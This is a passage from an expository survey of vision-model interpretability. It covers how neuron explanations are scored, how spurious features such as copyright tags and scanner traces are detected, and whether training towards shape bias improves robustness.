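IoU, the overlap score from Network Dissection, is lower for both the broad name, "dog", and the narrow one, "brown spaniel", than for "brown dog". The last column shows the AUROC that a test with generated images would give, counting a tie between a generated and a random image as half. If a fifth of the generated dogs are brown, a generated dog scores higher than a random image with probability 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 and ties with probability 0.794, so the AUROC for "dog" is 0.198 + 0.397, or about 0.60. "Brown spaniel" gets the same AUROC as "brown dog" because every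 brown spaniel activates the neuron.

### How names go wrong

| Mistake | Example | A test that can miss it | A test that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "dog" for brown dogs | Top-activating images | New images that match the name, including dogs of other colours |
| Too narrow | "brown spaniel" for brown dogs | Generated images | Checking the name against everything that activates the neuron |
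| Right only for the strongest responses | "brown dog" for a neuron that also responds weakly to brown horses | Top-activating images | Images from the neuron's whole range of activation |
| Names something nearby | "bird" for a neuron that responds to branches | Top-activating images | Branches without birds, and birds without branches |
| Accurate but irrelevant to the decision | "grey" for a colour neuron that the classifier ignores | Any test of the neuron's response alone | Changing the neuron's activation and measuring the class score |

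In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue that most mistakes about what activates a neuron are versions of choosing a name that is too broad or too narrow. "Bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds, and "dog" is too narrow for one that responds to both dogs and mazes. Naming the bird when the neuron responds to the branch, a mistake that Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias, can be both. "Bird" is too broad because birds in flight don't activate the neuron, and too narrow because bare branches do.

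### Drawing pictures from the name

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues designed *CoSy* to compare naming methods without human raters. An image generator draws 50 pictures from a name, and a program compares the neuron's activations for these pictures with its activations for a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUROC. The other is the mean activation difference:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean on generated pictures} - \text{mean on control photographs}}{\text{standard deviation on control photographs}}$$

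If a neuron averages 0.7 on the generated pictures and 0.2 on the photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the MAD is 5.

To check the method, Kopf and colleagues applied it to neurons in the final layers of four networks, where each neuron stands for a known class. The correct names had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had between 0.44 and 0.49. They then scored names for 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect's names scored 0.95 and MILAN's 0.44, which is no better than chance. INVERT, a method that chooses from the labels of an existing image collection, scored 0.96, but it selects its names by AUROC, which gave it an advantage.

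MILAN's low score is partly due to the test. Its captions include "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw even if they are accurate. Scores for all the methods also fell in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18. Neurons for colours and textures are common in early layers, so CoSy may be least reliable for the features that matter in the texture debate. The naming models may add to the problem. According to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), captioning models such as BLIP learn mostly from descriptions of whole images, which biases them towards objects over fine textures.

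A name's score also depends on what the image generator draws by default. If it usually draws brown dogs when prompted with "a dog", the broad name "dog" will score almost as well as the correct name, "brown dog".

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *Letting the neural code speak*, on descriptions of neurons in monkeys' brains. Working with "digital twins", which are computer models of the neurons, they described both what activates each neuron and what suppresses it. For V4, a middle stage of visual processing, pictures generated from the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Pictures from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images met these thresholds for only about 10% of neurons. Testing both directions is more demanding than CoSy, but a description that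 is too narrow can still pass. "Brown spaniel" would pass for the brown-dog neuron, because a brown spaniel would excite it as strongly as any other brown dog.

### Which scores can detect a bad name?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng collected 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies, and tested whether each would fall when a correct name became wrong. They started with a neuron and the list of images that its name matches. In the Missing Labels Test, they randomly removed about half of the images, which makes the name too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they doubled the list by adding random images, which makes the name too broad. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, both on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

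| Score | An example of its use | Real neurons whose score fell, labels missing | Real neurons whose score fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Rating top-activating images | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUROC on images matching the name | CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | Checking classifiers built from named concepts | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% |
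| Correlation | Comparing predicted and actual activations | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, IoU, the closely related F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because neurons are often active, and concepts often present, in only a few images. In the brown-dog example, a name that matched no image would be 99% accurate, since the neuron is inactive for 9,900 of the 10,000 images. Replacing the random extra labels with those of a real broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", gave almost the same results.

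Passing or failing these tests doesn't settle how good a score is. On neurons with known concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each score ranked correct names above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, but precision, which had failed the tests, reached 0.80, almost the same as IoU's 0.81.

They also explain that tests with generated images tend to use scores that favour narrow names because the control photographs may contain unlabelled brown dogs, and a score sensitive to missing labels would then penalise the name "brown dog" even when it is correct. They suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with human ratings of real ones, then combining the two.

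### Asking people about more than the top images

Human raters usually see only the images that activate a neuron most, because rating every image is expensive. Checking one name against all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a cheaper way to estimate the correlation between a name and a neuron's activity. They mostly showed raters images that strongly activated the neuron and that a vision-language model, SigLIP, rated as matching the name. They then weighted the answers to correct for this uneven selection.

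Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of images, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. At that rate, a single rater going through the brown-dog collection would correctly mark 87 of the 100 brown dogs but wrongly mark about 1,290 other images. These errors would lower the correlation for a perfect name from 1 to about 0.21. To reduce their effect, the researchers combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely each image was to match the name. Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

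The study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks and five naming methods, with 90 images per name and two raters per image. These are the average correlations when the prior is the same for every image:

| Naming method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
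| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it could use only one concept. It was the only method in the comparison designed to fit the neuron's whole range of activation. It also relies on SigLIP, which was also used to select the images, and this overlap may have helped it. For the transformer, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is within the margin of error.

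Rating errors partly explain why all the correlations are low, so the low values don't show that most of the names are wrong. The ranking is still informative. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use large language models and can write detailed descriptions, yet neither clearly beat CLIP-Dissect, which picks a word from a list. The researchers think these methods focus on the strongest activations and so produce names that are too specific. MAIA did better than MILAN in an earlier test, but that test used generated images and doesn't penalise narrow names.

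### Can people predict how a neuron will respond?

One can also test whether people understand a neuron by having them predict its response to a new image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine at the opposite extreme. Participants then chose which of two new images activated it more. The study collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 neurons (or whole filters) in nine models.

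With ordinary photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the two new images also came from the extremes of the neuron's activation. When the researchers took them from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, with a matching change at the low end, performance fell sharply. People who seem to understand a neuron may therefore understand only its strongest responses, and a name based on the same top images is likely to describe only those responses too.

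Synthetic pictures, which a program adjusts until they activate the neuron strongly, helped less than photographs. On the slightly harder task, people who saw only synthetic examples performed close to chance. An earlier study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), asked people which of two patches of an image would change a neuron's activation more when covered. Synthetic pictures were no more helpful for that task than simpler alternatives.

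A program can now do the participants' task. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a model of visual similarity to match the new images to the examples. Its scores for individual neurons correlated with people's at 0.80, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. They used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The score shows whether a neuron's top images have something visible in common, but not whether a particular name describes it.

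Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. They replaced the neuron's strongly activating examples with images from the middle of its activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could still rule out the wrong answer by its similarity to the weakly activating examples.

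This matters for comparisons between models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct prediction with explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction without it})$$

ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%. With the new results as the baseline, ResNet-50 gains about 23 points and the transformer about 26, so the ranking reverses.

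To avoid the problem, Colin and colleagues dropped the two-choice format. Participants saw examples with heat maps, then either clicked where in a new image they expected the feature to respond, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The study compared features from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, using answers from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from a transformer trained on class labels scored 86 and those from DINOv2 scored 71.

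People were most confident about DINOv2's features, at 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.61 for the transformer trained on labels, yet their descriptions of DINOv2's features agreed least with one another. The differences in confidence are small, but they show that people can be confident in a wrong name. Features that responded in a small area were generally easier to understand than those that responded across much of the image. Names for features that depend on a whole outline or scene may therefore need more checking than names for features that respond to a small patch of fur.

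Agreement between people doesn't prove that a name is right. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described generated images for 100 features without knowing which method had produced them, and a program measured how similar their descriptions were. Such a test can show that a set of images has a clear common subject, but not that the feature responds to it. Oikarinen and colleagues also object to scoring a name by its similarity to a human description, as the MILAN study did, because some neurons respond to several things or to patterns that are hard to describe.

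### Does the feature affect the answer?

A name can pass all these tests even if the feature it describes has no effect on the classifier's decision. In the invented classifier that sorts elephants from cats, "grey" passes as a name for the colour neuron, but switching that neuron off would leave every answer unchanged.

As with the "snow" neuron for ski resorts, switching a neuron off can't show that its name is right. Testing the name requires changing the image. A researcher could recolour a brown Labrador black and check that the neuron's activation and the class score both fall, then restore the neuron's original activation while leaving the dog black. If the score recovers, the colour affected the answer through this neuron. If it stays low, the classifier must be detecting the colour change somewhere else.

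## How are unwanted features found in a model's mistakes and training images?

A program that recognised horses in photographs relied on a copyright tag in the corner. Nobody noticed for almost a decade, because the test photographs had the tag too and the program scored well on them. Researchers now look for such features by grouping a model's mistakes, by asking people what its most important neurons respond to, and by tracing its predictions back to the training images. Grouping mistakes doesn't require access to the inside of the model, but it can miss a spurious feature that appears in all of a class's validation images (images held back to check the model), because that feature may cause no mistakes.

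### The horse and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small patches in each area of a picture and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at ranking horse photographs above the others, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

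The researchers then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the class score and passes it back through the layers, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share that neuron *j* has received, and $z_{ij}$ is what the earlier neuron *i* contributed to it. If a neuron has a share of 10 and two earlier neurons contributed 3 and 2 to it, those two receive 6 and 4. At the end, every pixel has a share, and the pixels' shares add up to the class score.

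The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heat maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output.

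People call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's face and couldn't answer without seeing it.

Going through heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work:

1. A program computes a heat map for every image of a class.
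2. It shrinks the heat maps to the same size and shape.
3. It sorts them into clusters of similar heat maps.
4. A person inspects the clusters that are clearly separate from the rest.

The program found four clusters for the horse photographs. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other things found at riding events. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it relied on the tag.

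The same program exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the heat maps by eye. The network needed square pictures, so software had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

Clustering heat maps doesn't depend on the classifier's mistakes, so it can find an unwanted feature even if that feature helps the classifier on every test image. But it compares only the location of the evidence in each image, so it is better suited to finding a tag in a corner than a horse's coat or outline.

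### Grouping and describing the mistakes

Some models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays rely on the drain that doctors insert to treat it. They often fail on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that looks for such groups of images and describes them:

1. CLIP, or a similar model for medical data, turns each validation image into a list of numbers.
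2. A program sorts the images into groups that look alike and have the same kind of error.
3. For each group, it averages the numbers and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase, from a list of thousands, that best matches what remains.

In the second step, the program adjusts the groups to make the observed images, labels and predictions as probable as possible. The probability for image *i* is

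$$p_i = \sum_j P(j)\; p(z_i \mid j)\; P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

where *j* is a group, $z_i$ is the image's list of numbers, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction. A larger γ gives more weight to the type of error and less to whether the images look alike. The subtraction in the third step keeps the description from naming the class itself. For a group of misclassified waterbirds in forests, it removes most of what the waterbirds have in common and leaves the forest.

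Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew the right group, including medical images and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of the cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. In the natural-image cases where the class was correlated with another feature, Domino's first description was right 41% of the time, and one of its first ten was right 55% of the time.

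These correlation cases are the closest to the problem of spurious features, and in them a much simpler method, sorting the images by true and predicted label, found the groups better than Domino did. This makes sense because if a classifier recognises birds by the sky behind them, most of the birds it misses will be birds without sky. The missed birds are already close to the right group, which still has to be described.

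Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start from such a group. Their method, B2T, writes a caption for each misclassified image of a class and extracts the most typical keywords from the captions. It then uses CLIP to score each keyword *a*:

$$\text{score}(a) = \text{sim}(a, \text{misclassified}) - \text{sim}(a, \text{correctly classified})$$

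where "sim" is the average similarity between the keyword and the images of the class in that group. They tried this on Waterbirds, a collection in which researchers placed cut-out birds on backgrounds of land or water, usually the background that matches the bird. For misclassified waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" scored 2.27. "Bird" scored −0.09, because it fits the correctly classified images just as well.

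A keyword needs interpretation because it can name either the misleading feature or its opposite. "Forest" describes the waterbirds that the classifier gets wrong because it associates waterbirds with water. Similarly, "man" was the keyword for blond people whom a hair-colour classifier got wrong, because it had learned to associate blond hair with women. But in ImageNet, CLIP mistook ants for bees when there was a flower in the picture, so the keyword "flower" names the misleading feature itself.

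The keyword can also be literally wrong. For photographs of wardrobes from low-income countries, B2T returned "cave", because the wardrobes were often in dark rooms. For pictures with artificial frost, it returned "window". Some apparent classifier mistakes are actually labeling errors. The keyword "bee" for misclassified flies revealed photographs of bees that ImageNet labels as flies.

Five captioning models all found the main keywords, such as "man" and "forest", but they differed on finer ones, such as "rainforest". Kim, Mo and colleagues warn that captions may be uninformative for medical and satellite images. Captions also rarely mention what is missing from a picture, so if the horse classifier failed on horses without a copyright tag, the captions probably wouldn't mention that the tag was missing.

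If a feature is in every validation image, such as a tag on every horse, Domino and B2T might have no mistakes to work with, so better captions wouldn't help. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs can give a false sense of security, since a model may be failing on groups the tool doesn't find.

### Asking people what the important neurons respond to

*Salient ImageNet* avoids this problem by starting from the neurons that contribute most to a class, whether or not the model makes mistakes. It uses the 2,048 neurons just before the final layer of a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, because such neurons tend to be easier to interpret. The importance of a neuron for a class is

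$$\text{importance} = \text{average activation on images given that class} \times \text{weight for that class}$$

A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 has an importance of 1. A second neuron with a weight of 3 but an average activation of 0.2 has an importance of 0.6.

For each of the five most important neurons, workers saw the five images that activated it most, with heat maps. They also saw versions of these images that a program had altered to activate the neuron more strongly. The altered versions helped when a heat map covered two things. In one case, the heat map covered a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers then judged whether the pattern the neuron responded to was part of the main object.

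The study covered 232 ImageNet classes and five neurons for each, or 1,160 neuron-class pairs. Workers judged the pattern to be spurious in 160 pairs, and 93 classes (40% of those studied) had at least one such pair. The share could be different across all 1,000 classes, because the researchers had chosen classes with especially high or low accuracy.

The researchers also used the judgements to test other networks. For each pair, they took the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most and used the heat maps to mark the relevant region. They then added a little noise to the marked regions and measured how much accuracy fell. For drakes, noise on the spurious regions reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the duck reduced it by less than 5%. Across all the classes, four standard networks were about as sensitive to noise on the spurious regions as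 to noise on the objects.

Another check is to show a classifier the spurious feature without the object, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag and the sports car. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They looked for features with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that vary most, and confirmed that a spurious feature alone was enough to make a classifier predict the class. Their test images, called Spurious ImageNet, can be used to run the same check on any ImageNet classifier. This check gives stronger evidence than a worker's judgement that a neuron responds to the background, because it shows that the feature can determine the prediction.

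Both methods require a person to see the feature. *Salient ImageNet* notes that its approach may miss features without a location in the image, such as a person's gender. It also examines only five neurons per class, so it could miss a feature that many neurons each respond to weakly.

### Tracing a prediction to the training images

A heat map of a test image can't highlight something that isn't in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) showed this with a ResNet-18 trained to tell sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, but not to the test images. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, an ordinary heat map highlighted the sheep, which didn't reveal the cause.

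Their method makes a heat map of the training images instead. First, it finds the training images that influenced the prediction. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and its gradient lists how quickly it changes with each weight. If a training image and a test image have similar gradients, a training step on one should also help with the other. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

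$$S = \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert}$$

In a network with only two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give *S* = 24/25 = 0.96, so the training image improves the test prediction. Gradients of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) give *S* = −1, so the training image makes the prediction worse. The second step calculates how much *S* would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly. The pixels with the largest effect form the heat map.

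For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heat map highlighted the square. In another test, without a planted feature, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. Of the two most harmful training images, one showed a Dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. The other showed both a dog and a sheep, and the heat map highlighted the dog.

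To check the heat maps, Bacha and George kept only the most influential 20% of a training image's pixels and trained a small network for one more step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, the loss rose by 0.083. The difference was no longer clear once they kept 70% of the pixels.

The method can start from a correct prediction, so it could expose a feature that is present in every validation image. A person still has to look at the highlighted pixels and recognise what they have in common, which is easy for a red square and much harder for a texture. The method also requires the training images, the network's weights and a comparison between the test image and every training image.

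### Do large vision-language models have the same fault?

CLIP gives higher scores to teachers in classrooms, and larger models that answer questions about pictures make similar mistakes. For example, a model may see a person with an umbrella and answer that it is raining, although the sun is out. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 such cases, starting from the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

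1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o looked at its mistakes and proposed a spurious feature for 1,717 of them.
3. Two of the researchers reviewed these and accepted 194.
4. For each of the 194, an image generator drew ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. The right answer was the same for all 20.
5. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the feature.

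The last step tests the explanation directly, but it isn't very strict. A model with an even chance of answering correctly on every picture, with or without the feature, would still do at least three pictures worse on the ten with the feature about 13% of the time, and each case could pass with any of three models.

Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. Guessing would get 40.7% of the questions right.

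| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

No model scored above 37.9% on the original questions, though these models are now several generations old. Comparing these scores with those on ordinary questions exaggerates the effect of spurious features, because the original questions are ones that GPT-4o had got wrong. That selection guarantees GPT-4o a low score, and some of the questions may be hard for other reasons. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and the models did better on them, though still far worse than on ordinary questions.

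Warning the models about spurious features improved their accuracy. When a prompt told GPT-4o to describe any such features and then answer without using them, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16% to 42%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy only to 25%.

Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two open models on some of the 124 cases and tested them on others, so the spurious features in the test were new to the models.

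| Further training on | Llama 3.2 11B, new cases | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, new cases | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

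Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy on ordinary questions because they normally depend on shortcuts. The models could instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, since it was likely to be wrong in every generated picture used for training. That would help on new cases of the same kind and hurt on ordinary questions. Adding the matching pictures without the feature to the training set would help distinguish these explanations.

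### Traces of cameras and scanners

People cannot see some of the features they would have to name. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that the similarity that models like CLIP gave two images depended partly on how the images had been processed, for example by JPEG compression, and on the model of camera. An image search can therefore favour pictures with the same compression or camera as the query over pictures of the same thing. Domino uses such a model to group images, so it could in principle group photographs by type of camera and then describe the group by what they happen to show.

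In medicine, traces left by imaging machines can affect a diagnosis. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of the same model, which send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting sound waves. They found that each machine left its own traces, including different levels of noise and streaks from broken sensors.

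They then took images of people with and without peripheral artery disease from two of the machines and corrected the visible differences between the machines' images. A neural network could still identify perfectly which machine had made an image. Given data from all the laser's wavelengths, it could do so almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98) even from a patch of 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image.

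To test whether a disease classifier would use these traces, the researchers varied how strongly the machine was correlated with the disease in the training images. They measured this correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when all the patients were imaged on one machine and all the healthy people on the other. If there are equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a coefficient of 0.5 means that three-quarters of the patients were imaged on one machine and three-quarters of the healthy people on the other.

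At that strength, the classifier did well on test images with the same link or a stronger one, but did steadily worse as the link weakened or reversed. It tended to label images from one machine as diseased and images from the other as healthy. When the link in the training images was complete, its answers depended entirely on the machine. A classifier trained without any link did about equally well on all the test sets.

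Heat maps gave some warning. As the link grew stronger, the highlighted area moved from the tissue to the region above the skin, and then to an arc of noise that one of the machines produced. A viewer would have to know about that noise to recognise it. Comparing the error rates for each machine doesn't require this knowledge, but it does require test images of both patients and healthy people from every machine. A hospital can't make the comparison if it examines all its patients on one machine and all its healthy volunteers on another.

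## Does training a model away from texture make it better?

Networks trained to follow shape often do better on noisy photographs and sketches, but their greater reliance on shape is probably not the main cause. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that it was. Later experiments raised shape bias without improving robustness, and the most robust network in one of them had a fairly weak shape bias. Training towards shape can also make a network worse at tasks where texture is the better evidence, such as recognising materials.

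### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues built a training set called Stylized-ImageNet, in which texture doesn't help identify the object. A program repainted every ImageNet picture once, in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but the painting's brushstrokes replace its fur. The researchers used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so that a network couldn't do well on the conflict test by learning one method's quirks.

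A test with BagNet, which adds up evidence from small areas, checked whether the repainting had removed local texture. One version of BagNet uses squares only 9 pixels wide. When it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, the right class was among its top five guesses 70% of the time. When it was trained and tested on the repainted images, this fell to 10%. A full ResNet-50 fell only from 93% to 79%, so the repainted images still contain plenty of information for a network that can combine larger areas.

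The researchers trained one ResNet-50 only on repainted images, and it reached a shape bias of 81%. They trained two more on repainted images and ordinary photographs together, then trained one of these further on ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues later measured the shape bias of these two networks.

| Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection | Corruption error |
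|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 81% | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary | 23% | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and labels objects in photographs, and higher is better. Corruption error averages the mistakes across 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and frost. Lower is better, and a score of 100 means as many mistakes as AlexNet.

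The network trained only on repainted images has by far the strongest shape bias, but it shows none of the gains in accuracy or detection. It beat the ordinary network on most of the researchers' own distortions, such as added noise and reduced contrast, but was worse on blurred images. The network with the best accuracy and detection score has almost the same shape bias as the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shape helps with detection because the boxes drawn around objects follow their outlines. If so, the network trained only on repainted images should also have improved at detection, but it didn't.

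The repainted images probably did improve the accuracy of the last network in the table, as long as the network also trained on ordinary ones. It was 0.6 points more accurate than the ordinary network. It also had more training, but that probably doesn't explain the lead, because when Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) doubled the training of an ordinary ResNet-50 in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, its accuracy stayed at 76.4%.

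### Cropping, blur, noise and colour

Hermann and colleagues looked for the source of the texture preference in ordinary training. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. One test used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large version of another. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. This is evidence against Kayyam's view that the architecture itself causes the preference.

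A more likely cause of texture bias is random cropping. In standard training, the network is given a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A piece that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When the researchers trained on the centre of each photograph instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and also rose in three other networks. However, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

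They then altered half of the images during training. Colour distortion or blur alone raised shape bias to about 25%, and noise alone raised it to 31%. When they combined the alterations, the effects added up. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
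| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + altering 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias doesn't come only from fewer texture answers. The first steps didn't lower ordinary accuracy, but the later ones lowered it by several points.

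I would be careful with the sketches, though.

About two-thirds of the improvement came with colour distortion alone, when shape bias had risen by only six points. Sketches are mostly black and white, so a network that depends less on colour should do better on them whether or not it uses shape. In the last two rows, shape bias rises from 49% to 62% but sketch accuracy doesn't improve.

Architecture made less difference than these alterations. A ResNet-50 with a local form of attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20%, compared with 23% for a matched network with convolution. Three networks designed to resemble the visual system of primates scored 15%, 20% and 37%. Training without labels evidently mattered less than the alterations, too. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, had a shape bias of 37%, compared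 with 22% for one trained on labels. But training on labels with SimCLR's alterations gave a shape bias of 40%.

Hermann and colleagues could read shape from the activations of networks that mostly classify images by texture, but this became harder after ResNet-50's final averaging step and through AlexNet's last layers. The last layers of these networks therefore seem to discard shape information that earlier layers extracted.

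An experiment by Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, fits this account. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept its filters fixed, and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' outputs. After retraining on repainted images, the network gave 130 shape answers on 400 conflict images, up from 63. Retraining on blurred images instead raised its accuracy on blurred images from 43% to 77%. The filters already responded to much of what the network needed, but the network had given those responses little weight.

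### Is shape bias the cause?

Repainting photographs makes texture useless as a cue and also exposes the network to a much greater variety of images. Either effect could make the network more robust. To separate them, Mummadi and colleagues also trained networks on edge maps, which show an object's contours in white on black and so remove texture without adding any variety of style.

Each network was a small ResNet trained on 20 ImageNet classes. All except the ordinary one trained first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All of them classified about 87% of undamaged photographs correctly. The shape and texture columns show how many answers of each kind a network gave on 100 conflict images.

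| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
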